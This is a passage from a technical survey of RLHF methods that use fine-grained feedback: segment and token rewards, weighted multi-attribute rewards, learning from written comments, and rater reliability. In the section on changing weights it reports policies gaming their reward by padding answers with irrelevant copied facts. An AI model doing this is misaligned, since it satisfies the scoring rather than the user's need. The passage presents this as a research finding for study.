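The sentence rewards in that experiment needed no extra human labels, because the API could score any fragment. A reward model for general quality usually cannot. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore trained one to score short segments, using ordinary binary preference labels. A new segment starts wherever the original model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. The Bradley-Terry loss compares the average segment reward of the preferred answer with that of the other answer. If answers that mention "six minutes" are repeatedly preferred, that phrase should get a high reward.

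They trained policies with rewards for units of different sizes. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for length, and on Arena-Hard.

| Unit of reward | Phi3-mini, AlpacaEval | Phi3-mini, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 27.1% | 31.3% | 21.2% | 18.7% |
| Sentence or clause | 25.6% | 32.8% | not tested | not tested |
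| Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% | 25.1% | 30.4% |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% | 23.8% | 26.0% |

Segments did best in every column, but smaller units were not always better than whole answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that single tokens, which are often only parts of words, mean too little by themselves. The gain also depended on rescaling each reward according to its position in the text. Without any rescaling, the segment version scored 19.6% on AlpacaEval with Phi3-mini, well below the whole-answer version. All versions used the same human labels, so the improvement came from how training used them.

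*S2T-RLHF* (2026) proposes dividing a whole-answer reward among the sentences so that the shares add up to the original reward. The overall reward still determines whether the answer becomes more or less likely, so if E as a whole is below average, the method can assign most of the penalty to its second sentence but cannot make the two good sentences more likely.

### Asking people to mark the faults

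For their second experiment, Wu and colleagues collected human labels for both location and quality. The task was to answer an ambiguous factual question in a paragraph, using passages from Wikipedia. They first trained T5-large, a model from 2019, on 1,000 answers written by people. Workers then marked faults in its outputs for 2,853 other training questions, in three categories:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, which the researchers recorded for each sub-sentence (a stretch between commas or semicolons)
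- incorrect or unverifiable facts, recorded for each sentence
- missing information, recorded for the whole answer

The researchers chose these units after comparing pairs of workers on 300 examples. The workers seldom highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed on 83% of sub-sentences for relevance, 92% of sentences for facts and 85% of answers for completeness. Since about half the sub-sentences contained a relevance error, two people guessing at random would have agreed on relevance about half the time.

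The same workers also compared four outputs for each question by overall quality. Each task took about six minutes per question, because most of the work was reading.

The relevance and factuality reward models give each segment only +1 or −1. The completeness model, trained on pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry loss, gives the whole answer a real-valued score. It scored the more complete answer higher in 70.9% of pairs, while a reward model trained on the overall comparisons scored the preferred answer higher in only 57.2%, not far above guessing. Overall quality seems to have been harder to predict than a single well-defined fault.

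| Training | Relevant sub-sentences | Factually correct sentences | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers only | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| Plus one overall reward | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| Plus separate rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |

These figures are biased towards the last row, because they come from the reward models used to train that policy. People who judged answers to 200 test questions also found fewer errors of fact and relevance with separate rewards. They rated these answers more complete than the overall-reward policy's in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. On overall quality, they preferred the answers from separate rewards in 30.5% of comparisons and the other policy's in 24.5% (61 against 49), a gap that could easily be due to chance. The other policy had trained directly on overall preferences, so even matching it is a good result.

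This experiment changed both where scores were applied and which qualities they measured, so it doesn't show which change helped. It suggests that having only two score levels wasn't the main limitation, because two of the three reward models had only two.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ticked reasons from a list. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each version to the one before. Marking two answers as well as choosing between them took 455 seconds, 9% longer than just choosing. In human comparisons, the resulting model had an Elo rating (a chess measure of playing strength) of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on the choices between answers. The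 169-point gap corresponds to winning about 73% of the time, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points.

Much of the improvement probably comes from the rewriting. Training on only the first and last versions of each answer gave a rating of 1612, which is not significantly lower, so learning from each marked passage separately added little. The marks were still useful for guiding the rewrites. Annotators showed moderate agreement on which answer was better, but negligible agreement on the exact passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators did not have to mark every fault, so someone who left a passage unmarked did not necessarily disagree with someone who marked it. Wu and colleagues avoided some of this variation by defining a few narrow faults and ignoring the exact boundaries of the marked passages.

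### Changing the weights

Separate rewards let a developer change the balance between qualities without collecting new labels. Wu and colleagues kept the weight for facts at 0.5 and the weight for completeness at 0.3, varied the weight for relevance, $w_1$, and trained a new policy for each value.

| $w_1$ | Relevant sub-sentences | Factually correct sentences | Completeness score | Average length | Reward for a true but irrelevant sentence |
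|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 | −0.3 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 | +0.1 |

The last column helps explain the others. A true but irrelevant sentence with two sub-sentences earns 0.5 for accuracy and loses $w_1$ twice, so its total is $0.5-2w_1$. At a weight of 0.2 the total is 0.1, so padding an answer with facts from the passages raises its reward. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, the policy copied large parts of the passages, and the average length of its answers to the development questions rose from 102 to 179. Removing the factuality reward produced short, direct answers with many invented facts.

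The weights don't always work this predictably. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within the limit. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, so the policy maximised the length reward first at almost any weight. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With the researchers' own training method, this raised accuracy on the competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

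### Adding the scores up again

Many systems compute several scores and then train on their sum or average, which discards much of the distinction between them. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) averaged scores for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*. Their smallest model improved from 0.54 to 0.66 on that average, but they didn't train a policy on a single overall score for comparison, so the result doesn't show that separate scores helped.

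Suppose GRPO trains on a group of four answers: E, F, another answer with F's fault, and one without faults. Each gets 1 or 0 for accuracy and 1 or 0 for style. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 2, so E and F both have an advantage of −0.58. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that adding rewards before normalising them gives the same update to any two answers with the same total. Liu and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately within the group, add the results, and rescale them across the whole batch. Before the rescaling, E's advantage is −0.73 and F's is −0.42.

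E gets the larger penalty in this example because its fault is rarer in the group, not because a wrong time is worse than a pointless clause. In a group with only E and F, each answer's separately normalised advantages would cancel out, so training would favour neither answer. Separate normalisation preserves more distinctions, but they may not be the ones the developer cares about.

The method improved most of the results. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, it raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, compared with adding the rewards first. On mathematics, answers stayed within the length limit more often in every test, but accuracy was slightly lower in several. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that the method still combines the rewards before updating the policy, so conflicting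 preferences interfere with each other.

### More qualities without better predictions

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether scores for separate qualities produce a better reward model for generated images. The study used about 5,000 images made from more than 1,300 prompts. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it would serve a purpose, such as a phone background. The researchers averaged these ratings and, according to the paper's appendix, reduced every score in the study to two levels. The study therefore tests the effect of scoring more qualities, but not of using more levels or tying scores to more precise locations.

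One reward model learned to predict the overall judgement directly. The others predicted up to twelve attributes and then combined them in a weighted sum. Eight attributes described the image, for example whether it was distorted, bright or funny. The other four described how well its objects, actions, attributes and relations matched the prompt. AI models supplied all the attribute labels.

The direct model was better at telling good images from bad ones. It also needed fewer labels, since each attribute would need its own. The researchers picked 194 pairs of new images on which the direct model and the twelve-attribute model strongly disagreed, and asked three people to judge each pair. They preferred the direct model's choice in 25.6% of judgements and the other model's in 24.9%, and were unsure in 49.5%. On these pairs, the direct model no longer had an advantage, but the attributes still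 brought no benefit.

Collins and colleagues give several possible reasons. A weighted sum may be too simple a model. It cannot express, for example, that realism is worthless in a picture of the wrong object. The type of feedback also mattered, as labels for image quality alone did worse than labels for both image quality and match to the prompt. Finally, the AI models' labels may not have matched what people see.

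The scales also worked poorly for the human raters. When asked which image was funnier, they were unsure 98.6% of the time. Even for distortion, the clearest attribute, they were unsure 31.3% of the time. Judging all eight attributes took 186 seconds per pair, compared with 53 for the overall choice. Each attribute was a separate task, so the images had to be looked at again each time, whereas annotators of long texts could use one reading for several judgments.

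In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the human judgement with an artificial rule that labelled an image good or bad depending on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model trained on those three attributes outperformed one trained only on the good-or-bad label. Adding the other image attributes hardly helped, and training only on attributes that the rule didn't use made the predictions much worse. Separate scores can therefore help if the developer knows which qualities matter, but developers aren't given a list of the qualities that determine real human preferences. Wu and colleagues drew up their three categories for one narrow task, and they acknowledge that each new task needs its own.

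## How models are trained on written feedback

Separate scores can only capture faults that the developer has listed in advance. A rater who writes a comment can report any fault. Answer D in the egg example reads "Ten minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water." Suppose a rater writes:

"Ten minutes gives a firm yolk. Make it six. The rest is fine."

The comment identifies the fault (a firm yolk), its location (the words "ten minutes") and the correction (six minutes), and shows that the advice about cold water should stay. But training makes particular words more or less likely, and a comment doesn't specify which probabilities to change or by how much. Every method for learning from comments therefore needs a step that converts them into changes in these probabilities.

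### The case for comments

The main argument for comments is that a preference label doesn't record the rater's reason. A rater who prefers "Six minutes, then cold water. Enjoy!" to D may like the cooking time or the friendly ending, so a reward model trained on the label may learn to favour friendly endings. Many varied pairs would eventually distinguish the two explanations, but one comment about the yolk does so immediately.

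Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, place comments between rewards and demonstrations in the amount of information they provide. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of information about a whole answer, while a demonstration gives a full solution that someone has to write. A comment takes less work to write than a demonstration and can still show where an error is, which rule was broken or how to correct the answer. Much of this feedback already exists, because users criticise chatbots' answers and compilers print error messages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, give customer reviews and programmers' comments on each other's code as further examples.

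Advocates of written feedback also point out that language models have already learned from ordinary text what such comments mean. A model that can edit a recipe doesn't need hundreds of scored examples to learn what "make it six" refers to. This argument assumes that the model is good enough at following comments.

The methods fall into four groups according to what they do with the comment.

| Route | Use of the comment on D | Feedback needed after training? |
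|---|---|---|
| Refine and imitate | A model rewrites D, and the policy learns to write the new version | No |
| Condition on the comment | The policy learns which answers go with which comments | Yes, a favourable comment or label |
| Convert to token rewards | "Ten minutes" gets a negative reward, and the advice about cold water a positive one | No |
| Learn to do without it | The policy learns to give its revised answer at the first attempt, or to predict the comment | No |

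### Refining an answer and imitating the result

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) presents Imitation Learning from Language Feedback, or ILF. It works in a loop:

1. The model answers a prompt, and a person comments on the answer.
2. A language model reads the prompt, the answer and the comment, and writes several revised answers.
3. Another language model picks the revision that follows the comment best. For code, a set of tests can make the choice.
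4. The developer fine-tunes the original model to produce that revision from the prompt alone.

In the egg example, step 2 might produce three versions: "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water", one without the cold water, and one that still has ten minutes. Step 3 picks the first, and step 4 trains the model to give that answer to the original question. The comment never enters the fine-tuning data, so the trained model doesn't need one to answer.

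The paper also interprets ILF as Bayesian inference, in which the comment is evidence that updates the model. One way to write the update uses $x$ for the prompt, $y_0$ for the first answer, $c$ for the comment and $y_1$ for a revision:

$$q(y_1\mid x,y_0,c)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1\mid x,y_0,c)\;P(\text{follows }c\mid x,y_0,y_1)$$

The first factor is the distribution of revisions that the old model writes after reading the comment. The second is the probability that a revision really does what the comment asks. Here is the calculation with invented numbers:

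| Revision of D | Share of revisions written | Chance that it follows the comment | Share after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes, then cold water | 50% | 90% | 82% |
| Six minutes, no cold water | 30% | 30% | 16% |
| Still ten minutes | 20% | 5% | 2% |

Picking only the best revision, as ILF does, concentrates the distribution further. Fine-tuning on samples from $q$ then minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which brings the policy's answers to the prompt alone closer to $q$.

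RLHF also has a Bayesian interpretation. Its optimal policy, $\pi^*$, multiplies the original model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so the original model serves as the prior and the reward as the evidence. But RLHF minimises the divergence in the opposite direction from ILF, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$. RLHF therefore mainly penalises a policy for giving answers that the target distribution makes unlikely, whereas ILF mainly penalises it for missing answers that the target makes likely.

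The 2023 experiments used about 5,000 human comments to train GPT-3 models to summarise Reddit posts. Only the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, learned to use the comments. Fine-tuning it on its own revised summaries worked better than fine-tuning it on summaries written by people. However, one round of ILF did worse than generating 64 summaries and keeping the one that a reward model trained on binary preference labels scored highest.

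Model size is now less of an obstacle. When Wang and colleagues used ILF as a baseline in 2025, it raised the AlpacaEval score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 22.6 to 30.1.

ILF needs a new comment for each answer it refines, while a reward model trained on old judgements can score any number of new answers. ILF also trains only on the good revision. This makes the original answer less likely only indirectly, because probabilities have to sum to one.

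### Conditioning on the feedback

A developer can also keep D in the training data with the feedback on it, instead of rewriting it. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) do this in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* by putting two answers and a verdict on each into one training text. After the egg question, the text might continue: "A bad answer is: ten minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water. A good answer is: six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water."

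If $z$ is the whole text and $O$ is the set of positions occupied by the two answers, training maximises

$$\sum_{i\in O}\log p_\theta(z_i\mid z_{<i})$$

The model therefore learns to predict the answers but not their labels. By the time it predicts the good answer, it has already read the bad one and its label, so it can learn from the contrast. In ordinary conditional training, it sees only one answer at a time. Because the two answers differ by only one word, the model can also easily copy most of the good answer from the bad one. To discourage copying, Liu and colleagues randomly hide up to 5% of the earlier tokens. After training, the developer prompts the model for a good answer.

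The researchers generated these ordinary-language verdicts from existing preference labels, using templates such as "a good summary is" and "a worse summary is". Nobody wrote them about a particular answer, so the training text marks D as worse but doesn't include the fact that its cooking time is wrong.

In the Chain of Hindsight experiments, researchers trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and models from the OPT family, and asked 75 people to compare the results. On summaries, people preferred Chain of Hindsight to RLHF in 45.3% of comparisons and RLHF in 30.8%. They preferred Chain of Hindsight to ordinary conditional training in 42.3% of comparisons and conditional training in 29.6%. The smallest models, however, did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with plain fine-tuning on good answers.

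Another comparison tested the effect of wording, with one model trained on the varied phrases and another on plain binary feedback. People preferred the first in 15.1% of cases and the second in 10.6%, and called the other 74.3% ties. The binary-feedback model also beat RLHF, by 42.4% to 32.1%, so the method's advantage over RLHF depended little on the phrasing.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a user could control the quality of a summary. They asked for a standard summary, then a better one with the first still in the prompt, and then another improvement. The RLHF model wrote a high-scoring summary at the first request but failed to improve on it. The Chain of Hindsight model's scores rose at the second and third requests. Its training texts had included pairs such as "a bad summary is" followed by "a better summary is", so the test resembled its training much more closely than it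 resembled the RLHF model's. The test measured only whether the model could improve on its last attempt, not whether it could aim for a particular level of quality.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) extend this approach to verbal feedback in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*. Song and colleagues class both methods as feedback-conditioned (or feedback-conditional) policies, which treat a comment on an answer as the goal the answer was meant to achieve. If a rater calls an answer "correct but curt", the model trains on it as an example of how to be correct but curt.

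Bayes' rule gives the policy that such training approaches. Suppose the original model writes answer $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and raters respond to it with comment $c$ with probability $p(c\mid x,y)$. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, maximising the likelihood of each answer given its comment leads to

$$\pi(y\mid x,c)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y')}$$

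Suppose the original model writes answer A 30% of the time and answer D 70%, and raters give the comment "Perfect, the yolk was runny" to about half of the A answers and 1% of the D answers. When the developer puts that comment in the prompt, the probability of A rises to $0.15/(0.15+0.007)$, or 96%.

Conditioning a model on a desired comment $c$ gives the same policy as RLHF with the reward $\beta\log p(c\mid x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The developer doesn't have to fit a reward model or choose a reward scale, because the likelihood of the desired comment serves as the reward. Raters seldom repeat a comment word for word, so the policy has to generalise across different wordings of the same praise.

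This method makes little direct use of the correction that a comment suggests. If the training data pair D with "Make it six", the model learns to write D when that comment is in the prompt. It can learn the six-minute answer only from other examples that contain it. In ILF, a model uses the suggestion to write an answer that might not have been in the data.

### Turning a comment into token rewards

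Text2Grad uses the comment to locate each fault, then trains with ordinary reinforcement learning. In most of the experiments, GPT-4o first reasons about an answer, then writes a comment and quotes the phrases that the comment praises or criticises. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learns from these examples to write a comment and list the phrases itself, then serves as the reward model. Each token gets a reward $\delta_t$ of +1 if it is in a praised phrase, −1 if it is in a criticised phrase, and 0 otherwise.

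The basic update multiplies each token's reward by the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make that token more likely:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

For D, the reward model might mark the phrases like this:

| Phrase | Reward per word |
|---|---|
| "Ten minutes" | −1 |
| "in boiling water" | 0 |
| "then straight into cold water" | +1 |

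This step loses the correction. The rewards discourage "Ten" but don't encourage "Six", which the policy has to generate on its own before it can be rewarded for it. Song and colleagues object that the method produces the same kind of numerical signal as other reinforcement learning. The method also reduces the comment to three levels, though it applies them to phrases rather than to the whole answer.

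Longer phrases also count for more. If each word is one token, D receives −2 for the wrong time and +5 for the cold water, a total of +3, even though the answer is wrong. This can affect the word "Ten", because PPO credits a token with later rewards as well as its own. If PPO discounts later rewards by 5% per token, "Ten" receives −1.95 from its own phrase and +3.50 from the praise that follows. PPO's value network, which predicts future rewards, has to cancel this effect by learning that D would have received the praise for cold water whatever cooking time it gave.

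**The "nearly three times" claim.** Wang and colleagues state that token-level feedback is "nearly 3× more effective for early credit assignment". The figure comes from a formula. Let $\gamma\lambda$ be the factor by which PPO discounts a reward for each token that separates it from the token being credited. A reward at position $k$ reaches an earlier token $t$ with weight $(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}$. If the developer pays the same reward at the end of the text, at position $T$, the weight is $(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}$. The ratio of the two weights is

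$$\frac{(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}}{(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}}=(\gamma\lambda)^{-(T-k)}$$

With a discount factor of 0.95 and a fault 20 tokens before the end, the ratio is $0.95^{-20}\approx 2.8$. It would be 1.2 with a factor of 0.99 and exactly 1 with no discounting. For a fault 50 tokens before the end, a factor of 0.95 gives a ratio of 13.

The formula compares only discount weights and doesn't measure how well the trained policies write. A developer could remove the difference for this token by multiplying the final reward by 2.8, but that wouldn't locate the fault. The more important advantage of token rewards is that a penalty at position $k$ doesn't affect later tokens, whereas a penalty at the end affects every token.

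The measured improvements are much less than threefold. The summary column below shows ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely a summary's wording matches a human-written one. The code column shows the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt across four Python benchmarks.

| Training | Summaries | Code | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.195 | 61.1 | 22.6 |
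| DPO | 0.224 | 61.0 | 32.6 |
| ILF | 0.259 | 62.3 | 30.1 |
| PPO, one reward per answer | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| Text2Grad, phrases marked without reasoning | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |

On summaries, Text2Grad scored 11% higher than PPO, and Wang and colleagues report that it converged 22% faster. Its advantage depended on GPT-4o reasoning about the answer before marking phrases. When GPT-4o marked them directly, Text2Grad did worse than PPO on code and AlpacaEval, even though it still used token rewards. When nearly every token was labelled, about 70% of tokens had a nonzero reward, many of them function words, and the summary score fell to 0.196.

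Part of the gain on code may come from the test results and any error messages in GPT-4o's prompt, since its comments could pass on information about the correct program. On summaries, the researchers also replaced GPT-4o's comments with human ones, and the score was 0.286, close to the full method's 0.291. Converting comments to token rewards therefore works with human feedback too, at least on this task.

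The trained reward model was less reliable than the GPT-4o annotations it learned from. On general questions, GPT-4o had also marked as bad only 46% of the tokens that the reward model marked as bad, and the reward model found only 22% of GPT-4o's bad tokens. The policy still improved, perhaps because random errors partly cancel out over many answers. Human judges, however, found the reward model's annotations correct in 82% of cases on general questions and 94% on code.

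### From a better second answer to a better first one

A more direct way to use comments is to train the model in a conversation, where it answers, reads a comment on its answer and tries again. The model is trained with reinforcement learning to maximise the expected value of $r_0+r_1$, where $r_0$ is the reward for the first answer and $r_1$ is the reward for the second.

Song and colleagues argue that a policy can do well on this objective by learning to revise, without getting any better at answering unaided. Users usually want a good answer at the first attempt, when no comment is available. The goal should therefore be

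$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_0)}\big[R(x_0,y)\big]$$

where $x_0$ is the original prompt. They propose two ways to use comments for this purpose, under the name RL from Text Feedback. Both add a further update or loss to ordinary reinforcement learning on the two attempts.

**Self-distillation.** Let $x_0$ be the question, $y_0$ the first answer and $c_0$ the comment. The policy writes a second answer, $y_1$, from a prompt $x_1$ that contains all three. Training aims to make good second answers more likely when the policy sees only $x_0$.

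The second answers come from the wrong distribution for this purpose, because the policy wrote them with the comment in view. Importance weighting corrects for that by multiplying each reward by a weight $w$:

$$\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x_1)\,w(y)\,R(x_0,y)=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x_0)\,R(x_0,y),\qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x_0)}{\pi(y\mid x_1)}$$

The probability $\pi(y\mid x_1)$ cancels, and averaging the right-hand side over prompts gives $J(\pi)$. The correction is exact but often impractical, because the weight is a product of one ratio per token and small differences build up over a long answer. For a 100-token answer, the weight is about 130 if every ratio is 1.05 and about 0.006 if every ratio is 0.95.

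The weights also counteract the benefit of the comment. Suppose the comment raises the probability of the correct egg answer from 10% to 80%. Each time the policy writes that answer, the update counts it at only one-eighth of its value. Song and colleagues therefore leave the weights out and use

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_1)}\big[A(y_1)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_0)\big]$$

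This introduces a bias, but in the experiments training became more stable and the results improved. Limiting the size of the weights instead left training unstable.

The advantage $A$ also needs care. GRPO would normally subtract the average reward of the second answers, which removes the learning signal when the comments work so well that every revision in the group is right. Song and colleagues subtract the average reward of the first answers instead:

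$$A_i=r_1^{(i)}-\bar r_0$$

Here $r_1^{(i)}$ is the reward for the $i$-th second answer, and $\bar r_0$ is the average reward for the first answers. Suppose one of eight first answers about the egg is right and seven resemble D. A correct revision then has an advantage of $1-0.125=0.875$, even if all eight revisions are correct. A wrong revision has an advantage of $-0.125$, so training makes it less likely. The update shrinks to zero only when the policy's first answers are correct.

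Fine-tuning only on successful revisions, as in ILF, is a special case of this method in which correct revisions get an advantage of 1, wrong ones get 0, and there are no importance weights. The policy then learns nothing from failed revisions, and this version did worse in the experiments.

**Predicting the feedback.** The second method trains the policy to write the comment itself. After reading the egg question and answer D, it has to predict "Ten minutes gives a firm yolk. Make it six. The rest is fine." The loss is

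$$\ell=-\log\pi_\theta\big(c_0\mid g(x_0,y_0)\big)$$

where $g$ is a template that presents the question and answer and asks for a critique. A weight $\lambda$ determines how much this loss counts relative to the reward. Earlier researchers had used a similar technique, under the name forward prediction, to train dialogue systems in 2016.

The argument for training a policy to predict criticism is that it indirectly helps the policy avoid the fault. The same network predicts the criticism and writes the text, so the features it needs for recognising a wrong cooking time can also help it write the right one. A comment provides something to learn from every failure, whereas rewards alone may provide too few successes to learn those features. If the policy succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$, only that share of attempts contributes to a basic policy-gradient estimate. The average contribution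 is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and its typical variation to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Averaging $n$ attempts improves the ratio by $\sqrt{n}$, so a reliable estimate takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts, or about a thousand at a success rate of 0.1%.

Song and colleagues prove a version of this argument for a simplified policy early in training. They assume that the policy's answers come from a fixed distribution and that the comments cover enough of the features that matter.

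### Results on puzzles, mathematics and writing

The experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The comments came from Qwen3-235B, which is about thirty times as large. The table shows the quality of the first answer after training. The first five rows give the share of correct answers, and the last two give scores out of 10 from a language model. In Knights and Knaves, the solver must work out which speakers are lying. The mathematics results come from training on the DAPO problem set.

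| Task | Before training | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, two answers | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
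| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains were largest on the puzzles, where the untrained model rarely succeeded. This fits the argument that comments help most when rewards are scarce. On MATH500, the gains over single-answer GRPO were only two to four percentage points. The AIME test has 30 problems, so an increase from 5.8% to 8.8% means about one more problem solved.

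In most rows, GRPO with two answers did about as well as GRPO with one, which supports the claim that practice at revising doesn't transfer to the first answer. Binary Matrix is a large exception, where training on both answers raised first-answer accuracy from 12.5% to 95.0% without either of the new methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a conversation can therefore be enough for some tasks.

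Another baseline, Feedback Descent, uses comments to improve a piece of text without changing the model's parameters. It reached 5.5% on Knights and Knaves, no better than the untrained model, but scored 8.25 on LitBench, close to the new methods' scores.

To test whether the content of the comments mattered, the researchers replaced each one with a sentence that stated only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. For GRPO with two answers, the change barely affected first-answer accuracy on Knights and Knaves, presumably because even the original comments had done little to improve first answers under that method.

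This is good evidence that the policy used the text, but weaker evidence about human feedback, because a much larger model can put a good part of the solution into its comment. The 8-billion-parameter model may be learning mathematics from the larger model's comments. The published examples do show comments correcting specific errors. In some cases the policy had come to declare every problem infeasible, and comments helped it stop.

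A model trained to predict comments can also criticise its own work after training. Song and colleagues had such a model answer, critique its answer and revise it for up to five rounds. It improved more than a model trained only on rewards, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

### Other sources of help for the second answer

In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student, and the teacher's prompt contains extra information. The 2026 methods differ mainly in what that information is. According to Song and colleagues, the teacher's prompt in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) and *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) contains a demonstration of a successful attempt. For the egg question, it would contain answer A, and the teacher would guide the student toward similar answers. In RL from Text Feedback, it contains answer D and the comment on it,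 so the method doesn't need a correct answer beforehand.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) is closer to Song and colleagues' method, since it also learns from messages such as runtime errors, but they point out two differences. A program can usually produce those messages after training too, so the model doesn't have to manage without them. The self-distillation method also doesn't directly optimise a reward, whereas Song and colleagues use the reward to decide which revisions to encourage. This protects the student when a comment is wrong. If a rater mistakenly wrote "Make it sixteen", a method that copied every revision would teach the student the mistake. With Song and colleagues' method, the revised egg answer would earn no reward, and training would make it less likely or leave its likelihood unchanged.

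Other methods use only the model's own criticism. They are cheaper, but a model that has wrongly learned that ten minutes gives a runny yolk is unlikely to criticize D.

Whether to train a model to improve its first answer or to revise during a conversation depends on whether feedback will be available later. It makes sense to train a coding assistant to revise if it can run its program and get the next error message. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg may only find out that the answer was wrong after boiling it, so the first answer matters more. Comments from real users are harder to use than those in these experiments. Song and colleagues expect that developers would have to filter out noisy or subjective comments and summarize long conversations to fit them within the model's context.

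## Whether people can give real-valued judgements

Unlike a comment such as "make it six", a score of 0.85 needs a scale, and the main objection to real-valued feedback is that people don't share one. Two raters who agree about an answer may give it different scores, one rater's scores may drift during a day's work, and few people could reliably tell an answer that deserves 7.2 from one that deserves 7.4.

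A simple model separates these problems. Suppose answer $i$ has quality $q_i$, and rater $j$ gives it the score

$$s_{ij}=a_j+b_j\,q_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $a_j$ is the rater's leniency, $b_j$ is how widely the rater spreads scores, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. Take egg answers A, C and D, with qualities of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.10. A lenient rater with $a=0.5$ and $b=0.5$ scores them 0.96, 0.93 and 0.55. A harsh rater with $a=0$ and $b=0.6$ scores them 0.55, 0.51 and 0.06. The lenient rater's score for the wrong answer equals the harsh rater's score for the best one, although the two agree completely about quality. A developer can estimate and remove leniency and spread. Random error only shrinks with more ratings, and drift is awkward because $a_j$ itself changes over time.

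### How well raters agree

Much of the evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers have long paid people to score sentences, and some of it is discouraging. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), eBay users gave translated product titles one to five stars, and three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the same titles. The experts agreed little with each other (kappa = 0.12), and their average ratings did not correlate with the users'.

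That result doesn't show that comparisons would have worked better. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested both formats on translations and measured rater agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Agreement | Five-point rating | Choice between two |
|---|---|---|
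| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, after adjusting for each rater's use of the scale | 0.28 | not applicable |
| Of each rater with their own repeated judgements | 0.40 | 0.51 |

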